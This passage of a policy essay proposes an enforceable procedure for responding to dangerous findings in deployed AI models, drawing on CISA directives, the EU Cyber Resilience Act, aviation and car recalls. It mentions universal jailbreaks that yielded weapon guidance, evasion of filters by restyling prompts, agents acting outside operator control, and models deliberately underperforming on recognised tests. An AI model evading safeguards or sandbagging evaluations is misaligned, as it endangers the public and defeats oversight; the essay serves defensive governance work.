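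The problem has probably become harder since then. The security company Tenable cites a 2026 Verizon report that found that organisations fixed only 26% of catalogued flaws, while the number they had to patch grew by almost 50% in 2025.

### The 2026 directive

On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, that updates the 2021 rules. It mentions that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders even less time between a patch and the first attack. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, agencies now set the deadline by answering four questions:

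- Can someone reach the machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain total control, or only partial control?

According to SecurityWeek, an agency has three days to fix a flaw if any three of the answers are bad. Less urgent flaws get 14 or 60 days, and some can wait for the next major upgrade. An agency may also have to check whether an attacker got in before the patch. CISA recommends collecting the evidence first, since some of it disappears when a computer is switched off.

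The new directive is a more useful model for AI than the 2021 directive because it ties severity ratings to deadlines. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks rates severity in some detail but sets no response times for most levels. The new directive also covers some flaws that nobody has exploited yet. A flaw that is exposed to the internet, is easy to automate and gives an attacker total control gets the three-day deadline even if it is not in the catalogue.

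The directive has also had consequences for companies. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal use, had planned to make new rules on vulnerabilities mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought the date forward to 7 December 2026, when agencies must also start meeting the new timelines. It will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules after 7 March 2027. No new law was necessary, because the companies want to keep the government as a customer.

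### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Unlike CISA's directives, which bind the agencies that use software, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds the manufacturers of software and connected devices, from phone apps to baby monitors. Under the part in force since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

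The manufacturer must also tell affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026). The EU's code of practice for AI has no equivalent requirement.

A final report is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigating measure becomes available, so a manufacturer that takes six months to write a patch can wait that long to file it without breaking the reporting rule. The duty to repair starts later, on 11 December 2027, when the Act will begin to require manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities "without delay" and to have a policy on coordinated disclosure. They will have to keep managing vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

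National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). They can have a product withdrawn or recalled, and the most serious breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Once the repair duty is in force, the Act will have all four marks, although "without delay" is a much vaguer deadline than CISA's three days.

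The Act will cover AI models unevenly. It excludes software used only through a browser, but it covers installed apps and can also cover the servers they depend on if the app's manufacturer is responsible for them. The same chatbot could therefore be covered as a phone app but not as a website. A laboratory finding also doesn't trigger the duty to report. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that even a previously unknown flaw need not be reported without evidence that someone has maliciously exploited it.

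### Aircraft: the investigator and the regulator

In American aviation, one agency investigates accidents and another can order repairs. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommends changes after an accident but cannot impose them, much as UK AISI cannot make a developer change a model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can require changes by issuing an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists or will develop in other aircraft of the same design. Each directive says what operators must do and by when, sometimes before the next flight. An operator that misses the deadline breaks the law each time it flies the aircraft.

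The DC-10 airliner shows what can happen when a regulator leaves fixes voluntary. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The pressure loss partly collapsed the cabin floor, which damaged the controls, but the crew landed safely. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require a better lock and vents to protect the floor. The FAA did not issue a directive on either. Its head agreed with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, that the company would issue service bulletins asking airlines to make changes. Airlines had no legal duty to follow the bulletins.

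On 3 March 1974 the cargo door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 shortly after take-off from Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control and all 346 people on board died. The manufacturer had recorded one of the changes to that aircraft's door as completed before delivery, but workers had not made it. After the crash, the FAA made the changes compulsory.

The agreement imposed no duty, and nobody independent checked the work. A directive might have solved only the first of these problems, because an inspector who trusted the records would still have cleared the aircraft.

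Federal law now also requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation to the department in writing within 90 days, and to give reasons for refusing it. The answer is public. This doesn't force the FAA to act, but it keeps the department from ignoring a recommendation without explanation. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can require such an answer from a developer or a government department.

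### Cars: an ordered repair that many owners skip

An American car manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. It must then notify owners, normally within 60 days, and repair the defect for free. If the manufacturer disputes the defect, NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation. The agency can also seek civil penalties.

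Car recalls have all four marks, yet typically only about two thirds to three quarters of recalled cars get repaired. The law requires the manufacturer to offer a repair but generally doesn't require the owner to get it, and the owner may have moved, sold the car or decided the repair isn't worth the time. Repair rates tend to be lower for older cars.

Carmakers can fix some defects with a software update, so owners don't have to take the car to a garage. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an over-the-air update to strengthen its checks that drivers were paying attention while using its Autopilot system. But in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because some updated cars had crashed.

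| Procedure | Duty to act | Deadline | Authority | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's directives | Agency fixes the flaw or disconnects the machine | From 3 days for the most urgent flaws | CISA | No fine for agencies; cloud services can lose certification |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer reports exploited flaws; from December 2027 it must also remedy flaws | 24 and 72 hours for the first reports; "without delay" for repairs | National market surveillance authorities | Fines, withdrawal or recall |
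| Airworthiness directive | Operator makes the required change | Set in each directive | FAA | Every further flight is a violation |
| Vehicle recall | Manufacturer tells owners and repairs for free | 5 working days to tell NHTSA; normally 60 days to tell owners | NHTSA | Civil penalties or an ordered recall |

### What RAND found in seven regimes

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines what makes such rules effective. It compares seven US security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The study identifies four necessary elements: an overseer with authority, money and expertise; clear requirements; ways to verify compliance; and means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps in security remained.

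RAND's elements add verification and capacity to the features of an enforceable procedure. The DC-10 case shows why verification matters. Capacity is a concern for AI because both CAISI and the EU's evaluation unit are small.

Mitch and colleagues then outline four approaches for AI. A compulsory regime, with audits, inspections and the power to suspend a developer's operations, would give the most security and put the heaviest burden on companies. Extending FedRAMP to AI would affect only developers that want federal business. An industry body could certify its members, or developers could regulate themselves with government help. RAND expects the last two to be less burdensome for companies and less reliable.

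Those ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the study is about protecting developers' systems and models, not acting on test results. Still, the FedRAMP option looks more practical after June 2026, when an existing purchasing programme tightened its rules within days while the bills in Congress were still waiting for a vote. The FedRAMP option's weakness, which RAND identifies, is that a developer that finds the rules too strict can stop selling to the government and keep selling to everyone else.

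### What carries over to AI

The older procedures suggest that the duty to act should begin before an attack. In 2021 CISA made the duty depend on a known attack because it had to choose among so many flaws, with more than 25,000 new ones in 2022 alone. Government AI testers produce far fewer findings, so someone could rate each one. If a model can help people make biological weapons, the first known misuse might be the disaster that the testing was meant to prevent. The FAA acts when an unsafe condition is likely to appear in other aircraft, and that standard fits such findings better.

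Repairs should also reach users faster than they do with cars, because a developer can update a hosted model for everyone at once. This again doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

The difficult part is deciding when a model is fixed. A scanner can often detect whether a server has a patch, but a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so the tester has to estimate how often it works. Suppose a rule says that a reported jailbreak must succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts. A run of 100 failures would prove little, because a jailbreak that works 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The tester needs about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 if the limit is 0.1%.

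Automated tests make it practical to run that many attempts. But the calculation assumes independent attempts with the same technique, and a real attacker will change the wording, so a retest has to include variations the developer has not seen. It can show that a particular weakness is much harder to exploit, but not that the model is safe from jailbreaks in general.

A fix can also make the product worse. CISA removes a flaw from the catalogue if the patch causes a significant unforeseen problem worse than the flaw, and relists the flaw once the maker has corrected the patch. The FAA accepts an alternative repair if the operator shows that it provides an acceptable level of safety. Both ideas would suit AI. After the Fable 5 ban, Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported jailbreak but also interrupted harmless coding more often. An authority that measured both effects could let the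 developer find a less disruptive filter, as long as it still blocked the jailbreak.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to fit into these procedures, because there may be nothing to repair. CISA's catalogue excludes flaws without a remedy. CISA also tells agencies to disconnect machines they cannot fix, which for a model would mean withdrawing it, even from defenders. The FAA has a milder option for grounded aircraft, a special permit to fly to a place where mechanics can repair them. Limiting a model's advanced cyber functions to vetted defenders is a similar compromise, though defenders would need access for much longer than a single flight takes.

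### Disclosure for jailbreaks

Whatever duty applies, the developer first has to receive the finding. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

Even when a developer has an address for reports, it may not respond to them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a danger can later help someone prove negligence. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons,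 but researchers must sign confidentiality agreements that can prevent them from ever publishing their findings, even after a fix. It is also unclear whether those agreements let researchers warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is more open and requires no such agreement.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI have worked on adapting the software process to AI models. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* sets out their principles for programmes that invite outsiders to report ways around a model's safeguards. The principles are based partly on UK AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest, according to Professional Security. They are suggested best practice, so a developer can ignore them.

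Many jailbreaks also affect more than one company. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that universal jailbreaks are coordination problems rather than bugs in a single product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would rate each report on a common scale, warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how long each fix took. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from several American universities released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's process, but it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

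Google says that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Google is probably right that the deeper weakness will take long-term work, since UK AISI keeps finding new jailbreaks. But reporting individual jailbreaks is probably still useful, because OpenAI and Anthropic fixed many of those that UK AISI reported.

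The threat of publication works less well for AI than for other software. When a researcher publishes a software flaw, customers can often protect themselves by disconnecting a machine or changing a setting. Customers of a hosted model cannot repair its filters, and the potential victims of a biological weapon may not be customers. Publishing a working jailbreak would mostly help attackers, so a responsible researcher may keep quiet even if the developer does nothing. Researchers can embarrass the developer by publishing the existence and severity of the weakness without the method, but a firm deadline would have to come from someone who can enforce it.

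## What a complete response procedure would contain

A working procedure needs more than an enforceable deadline, and researchers have proposed many of the other parts. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapted incident response from cybersecurity to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. Later proposals cover government offices, loss of control and outside evaluators.

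Together these proposals touch on all seven steps of response but leave most time limits unspecified, so all the deadlines and pass marks here are illustrative. The procedure is for a model that runs on its developer's servers, in a country whose law backs the procedure.

### Receiving the finding

Each developer needs a contact address for reporting findings, with someone monitoring it at all hours. The tester should send the finding to a government office at the same time, so that the developer isn't the only one deciding who else hears of it. Outsiders should also be able to use the address. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

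*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four qualities that a government body needs if it is to receive these reports. It must be able to keep secrets, understand the technical evidence, respond with adequate resources and legal authority, and act impartially. It is hard to find all four in one agency. CAISI understands the evidence but cannot order a fix, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could restrict Claude Fable 5 but regarded the analysis as CAISI's job.

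Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests that BIS receive reports and CAISI evaluate them, and acknowledges that neither currently has the power to demand reports. The two could work as a single response office if the law specified which one makes the final decision.

### Rating it

Each finding's rating should set its deadlines automatically, as under CISA's rules for software flaws. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks could supply the ratings for cyber findings, but biological findings and unauthorized actions would need separate scales. The duty to respond also has to start when the problem is found, because most legal definitions of an AI incident require harm to have already happened, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

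The deadlines in this illustrative table run from receipt, except in the last column, where they run from the day the developer submits its fix.

| Level | Typical finding | Containment in place | Fix or lasting limit submitted | Retest finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Narrow jailbreak that adds little to common tools | Not required | 90 days | Spot checks only |
| Medium | Jailbreak that helps novices with several harmful tasks | 7 days | 30 days | 10 days |
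| High | Universal jailbreak that speeds up experts' attacks | 24 hours | 14 days | 5 days |
| Critical | Help with weapons of mass destruction, or an agent still acting outside its operator's control | 4 hours | 7 days | 3 days |

Under Anthropic's scale, an assessor can raise a jailbreak's rating when it combines with other unfixed weaknesses to create a materially worse risk. This matters because flaws can look harmless on their own, as the two in ChatGPT Agent did until CAISI combined them with another attack.

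More drastic measures should require stronger evidence. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for a shutdown. A procedure could accept the tester's own logs as enough evidence for a mild, temporary measure. Before ordering a developer to restrict a function, the response office would have to reproduce the result with requests it wrote itself. Before ordering a withdrawal, it would also have to show that the model helps attackers in ways that weaker public models do not.

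### Deciding what to do

In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 am. By 5 am the security team has concluded that there was a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down without further approval.

Each developer and the response office should therefore name a decision-maker and a deputy. Staff on call should be able to impose mild measures themselves. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's production line, where any operator can trigger a pause. This authority helps only if staff use it. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the evaluation.

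*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. It proposes that a senior employee be formally accountable for the company's response to findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if the company's governance failed. Escalating in this order suits a weakness in internal monitoring, but it is too slow for a jailbreak that works on a public model. High and Critical findings should reach the senior employee, the board and the response office at the same time.

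In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers define escalation rules and practise them regularly. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers want such exercises to include government, companies and non-profits. An exercise can reveal basic problems, such as a deputy who doesn't have the authority to log in and restrict the model.

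### Containing the danger

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of containment. They are arranged here roughly from the cheapest for legitimate users to the most expensive:

1. Ban particular users. This works against a known attacker but not against a method that is spreading.
2. Limit how often people can use the model, which slows attacks that need many attempts.
3. Restrict features, for example by filtering outputs or limiting how independently the model can act.
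4. Restrict uses, for example by cutting off web browsing and other tools.
5. Shut the model down.

A developer can make these measures less disruptive by exempting customers it has already vetted, although an attacker might then try to take over a vetted account. Customers whose work affects people's safety should agree on a backup beforehand, such as an older model or a human operator. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest writing exceptions into service contracts, so that a guarantee of constant availability doesn't pressure the developer to restore a dangerous model.

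All five measures work only if the developer controls the model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. If control can't be regained, an order to the developer is useless, and society has to rely on having made its systems hard to attack.

### Repairing the model and testing the repair

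According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers currently set their own timetables for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act on a finding. Under this procedure, a developer would have to submit a fix by the deadline or, if the problem is a capability it cannot remove, a lasting limit on access.

Someone independent should then test the version that customers will use, which UK AISI could not do with GPT-5.5. The test should also include attacks that the developer has not seen. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that developers may increasingly set up their models to refuse prompts that resemble known jailbreaks. An attacker could get round this by changing the style of the prompt, while the model would refuse a harmless user who happened to write in the old style. The retest should therefore include dangerous requests in new styles and harmless requests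 in the old one.

For example, the pass mark could be at most one success in 600 attempts with new variants. If the attempts are independent, that result would give more than 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, but only for variants like those in the test.

Another possible measure is the cost of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports tests in which an attacker could get past Grok 4.5's safeguards in its weakest area for $24. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, which a government could use as a starting point for its pass mark.

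The result should include a description of the testers' access, because a clean result means less if they could see very little. Mehta proposes counting an hour of testing with full access to a model's internals as one hour, and an hour with only ordinary access as 0.2 hours, before a further adjustment for the tester's independence. Mehta calls these weights placeholders.

Testing should continue after a model passes, because attackers will keep trying. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously, partly to check whether corrective measures still work. CNAS proposes monthly meetings between government testers and developers to judge whether attack or defence is ahead. These meetings would be a good time to revise the pass marks.

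### Telling other people

People whose systems an agent has entered should hear about it the same day, even if the developer has not yet worked out the cause. Other developers should be the first to hear about a jailbreak, because the same technique may work on their models.

Kolt and colleagues would share safety information only with developers that contribute some themselves. This rewards participation, but if the information concerned a universal jailbreak, withholding it would leave the public exposed to the models of any company that stayed out. The response office should warn every developer that might be affected, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, and require contributions only for less urgent benefits, such as shared training data for filters. Kolt and colleagues would also give commercially sensitive details, such as how a developer trained its model, only to governments, but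 a warning about a jailbreak rarely needs to include such details.

The public needs to know that the weakness exists, how serious it is and what limits are in place, but not how to exploit it. FAR.AI produced two versions of the results summarised in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The public version, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), leaves out operational details of the jailbreaks. Developers received a full version before publication, and governments can request one.

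Developers will want to redact more than the dangerous details. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer could redact sensitive information but not criticism, and that the evaluator would say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and report its progress on them.

### Reasons, appeals and missed deadlines

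The response office should give written reasons for each rating and order, as De Mooy asked of the American framework. The developer could challenge a rating before an independent expert, who would decide within three days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar appeal for cases where the developer does the grading, and want published statistics to include how often a company's leaders overrule the expert. Containment would stay in force during an appeal, but a judge would have to review, within 72 hours, any order to withdraw a model.

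Each missed deadline needs an automatic result:

- If the developer misses one, it pays a daily fine and the next stricter form of containment takes effect.
- If the response office fails to give its reasons on time, its order lapses.
- If the retest is late and the developer is not at fault, containment drops to the next milder form.

These rules give both sides a reason to act on time. Under the third, a dangerous model could become easier to use because a tester was overworked. But without it, officials could keep a model restricted indefinitely by never finishing the test. A senior official could extend the time once if they published their reasons.

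### A worked example

Suppose a government institute finds a universal jailbreak in a publicly available model, and the jailbroken model writes working attack code that weaker public models cannot produce. The events and time limits in this example are invented.

| Time | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February 2027, 09:00 | The institute sends its report to the developer and the response office. The jailbreak worked on 18 of 20 requests. | Clock starts |
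| 09:40 | The developer's deputy decision-maker confirms receipt, because her superior is on a flight. | 1 hour |
| 14:00 | The response office gets the jailbreak to work on nine of ten requests it wrote itself. It rates the finding High. | 12 hours |
| 17:00 | The developer starts sending coding requests from customers it has not vetted to an older model. | 24 hours |
| 20:00 | The response office warns other developers. | 24 hours |
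| Tuesday 2 February, 15:00 | The response office sends its written reasons. The developer does not appeal. | 48 hours |
| Thursday 4 February, 09:00 | The public learns of the weakness and the limits, but not the method. | 72 hours |
| Friday 12 February | The developer submits a retrained filter. | 14 days |

The retest must finish by Wednesday 17 February. In the first version of the story, one of 600 new variants gets through, so the filter passes. It also blocks 3% of harmless coding requests, up from 2%, which the response office considers acceptable. The limits end that day, after 16 days in which customers could use the model for everything except coding. On 17 March the institute runs a shorter retest. The response office then publishes how long the repair took.

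In the second version, the filter blocks every prompt in the original report, but 48 of the 600 new variants (8%) get through, so the developer has not fixed the underlying weakness. It now has seven more days, until 24 February, and must also switch off web access and code execution for customers it has not vetted. The developer appeals, claiming that the answers are no longer useful to attackers. The independent expert compares those answers with the output of weaker models and rejects the appeal on 20 February.

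The developer submits a second filter on 24 February. By 1 March the testers have got 30 of 600 variants (5%) past it. The response office has two days to choose between a lasting limit and withdrawal. On 3 March it decides that only vetted customers may use the model for coding, because defenders need the model and the developer can monitor a small group. The office will review the decision every six months. The developer pays no fine, since it met every deadline. If it had submitted nothing by 15 February, the fines would have started the next day.

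### Would developers show testers less?

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They suggest a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from what they report.

This objection changes the design in two ways. First, nobody should be able to use a report in court against a developer that met its deadlines, but a developer that ignored the finding would lose this protection. Second, the law should require developers to give testers access to the most capable models, since a company facing deadlines could otherwise leave a voluntary agreement. Egan and colleagues recommend that the US government prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate.

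Where no such law exists, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. But neither a deposit nor a law can guarantee the candour Anthropic showed testers in 2025, and any enforceable procedure would probably make developers somewhat less open.

### Are test results too uncertain to justify an order?

A small test can justify a temporary measure. If a jailbreak works on 18 of 20 requests, its true success rate is probably between about 70% and 97%, and the developer should act at either end of that range. It is harder to judge how much the answers help an attacker, so the procedure requires a comparison with weaker models before a withdrawal.

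Results about how a model tends to behave, such as those from UK AISI's simulated attacks with GPT-6 Astra, are less reliable, so they should lead first to closer monitoring and a second test. But if an agent has already attacked a real system, there is no reason to wait. Passing a retest doesn't prove that a model is safe. Mehta cites evidence that advanced models sometimes deliberately do badly on tests they recognise.

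Because of this objection, the procedure would require stronger evidence for stricter measures and let unexplained orders expire. The objection would justify having no orders at all only if wrongly imposing a temporary limit usually did more harm than wrongly delaying one.

### Do fixed deadlines lead to hasty repairs?

O'Brien and colleagues warn that a repair may take considerable experimentation, and that developers have to check that it hasn't caused new problems. A fixed date for putting the model back on sale would make a hasty repair more likely. The procedure therefore sets a deadline for submitting a fix and keeps the limits in place until the fix passes.

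The developer still loses money while it waits, so it may submit a crude fix. The quickest is a filter that refuses almost everything, which is why the retest also includes harmless requests. A developer could also use up the testers' time by repeatedly submitting weak fixes. The objection is therefore a reason to add a rule that the response office must choose a lasting limit or withdrawal after two failed retests, as in the example, but it doesn't justify dropping the deadline.

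### Can one government act for everyone?

A government with authority over the developer of a hosted model can often protect users in other countries, but other governments can usually restrict the model only in their own markets. Medicine has the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues write that AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its paused vaccine trials.

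Mehta's answer comes from banking, where an international committee sets standards and national supervisors apply them. Governments would use the same form for reports and recognise each other's work. If Britain had tested a fix, for example, the European Commission could accept the result instead of repeating the tests. This would save time and require less work from scarce specialists, but governments would have to trust each other's testers and share sensitive findings.

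Rival governments may have an interest in warning each other. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Egan and colleagues recommend working with adversaries as well as allies on incident response.

None of this helps much with open-weight models, which O'Brien and colleagues exclude from their framework. Of the objections to the procedure, this one is the least resolved. Open-weight models need a separate rule that testing must come before the developer publishes the weights. The testers should examine what the model can do without safeguards. If they find a High or Critical capability, the response office has to decide whether to allow publication, because it cannot reverse the release afterwards.
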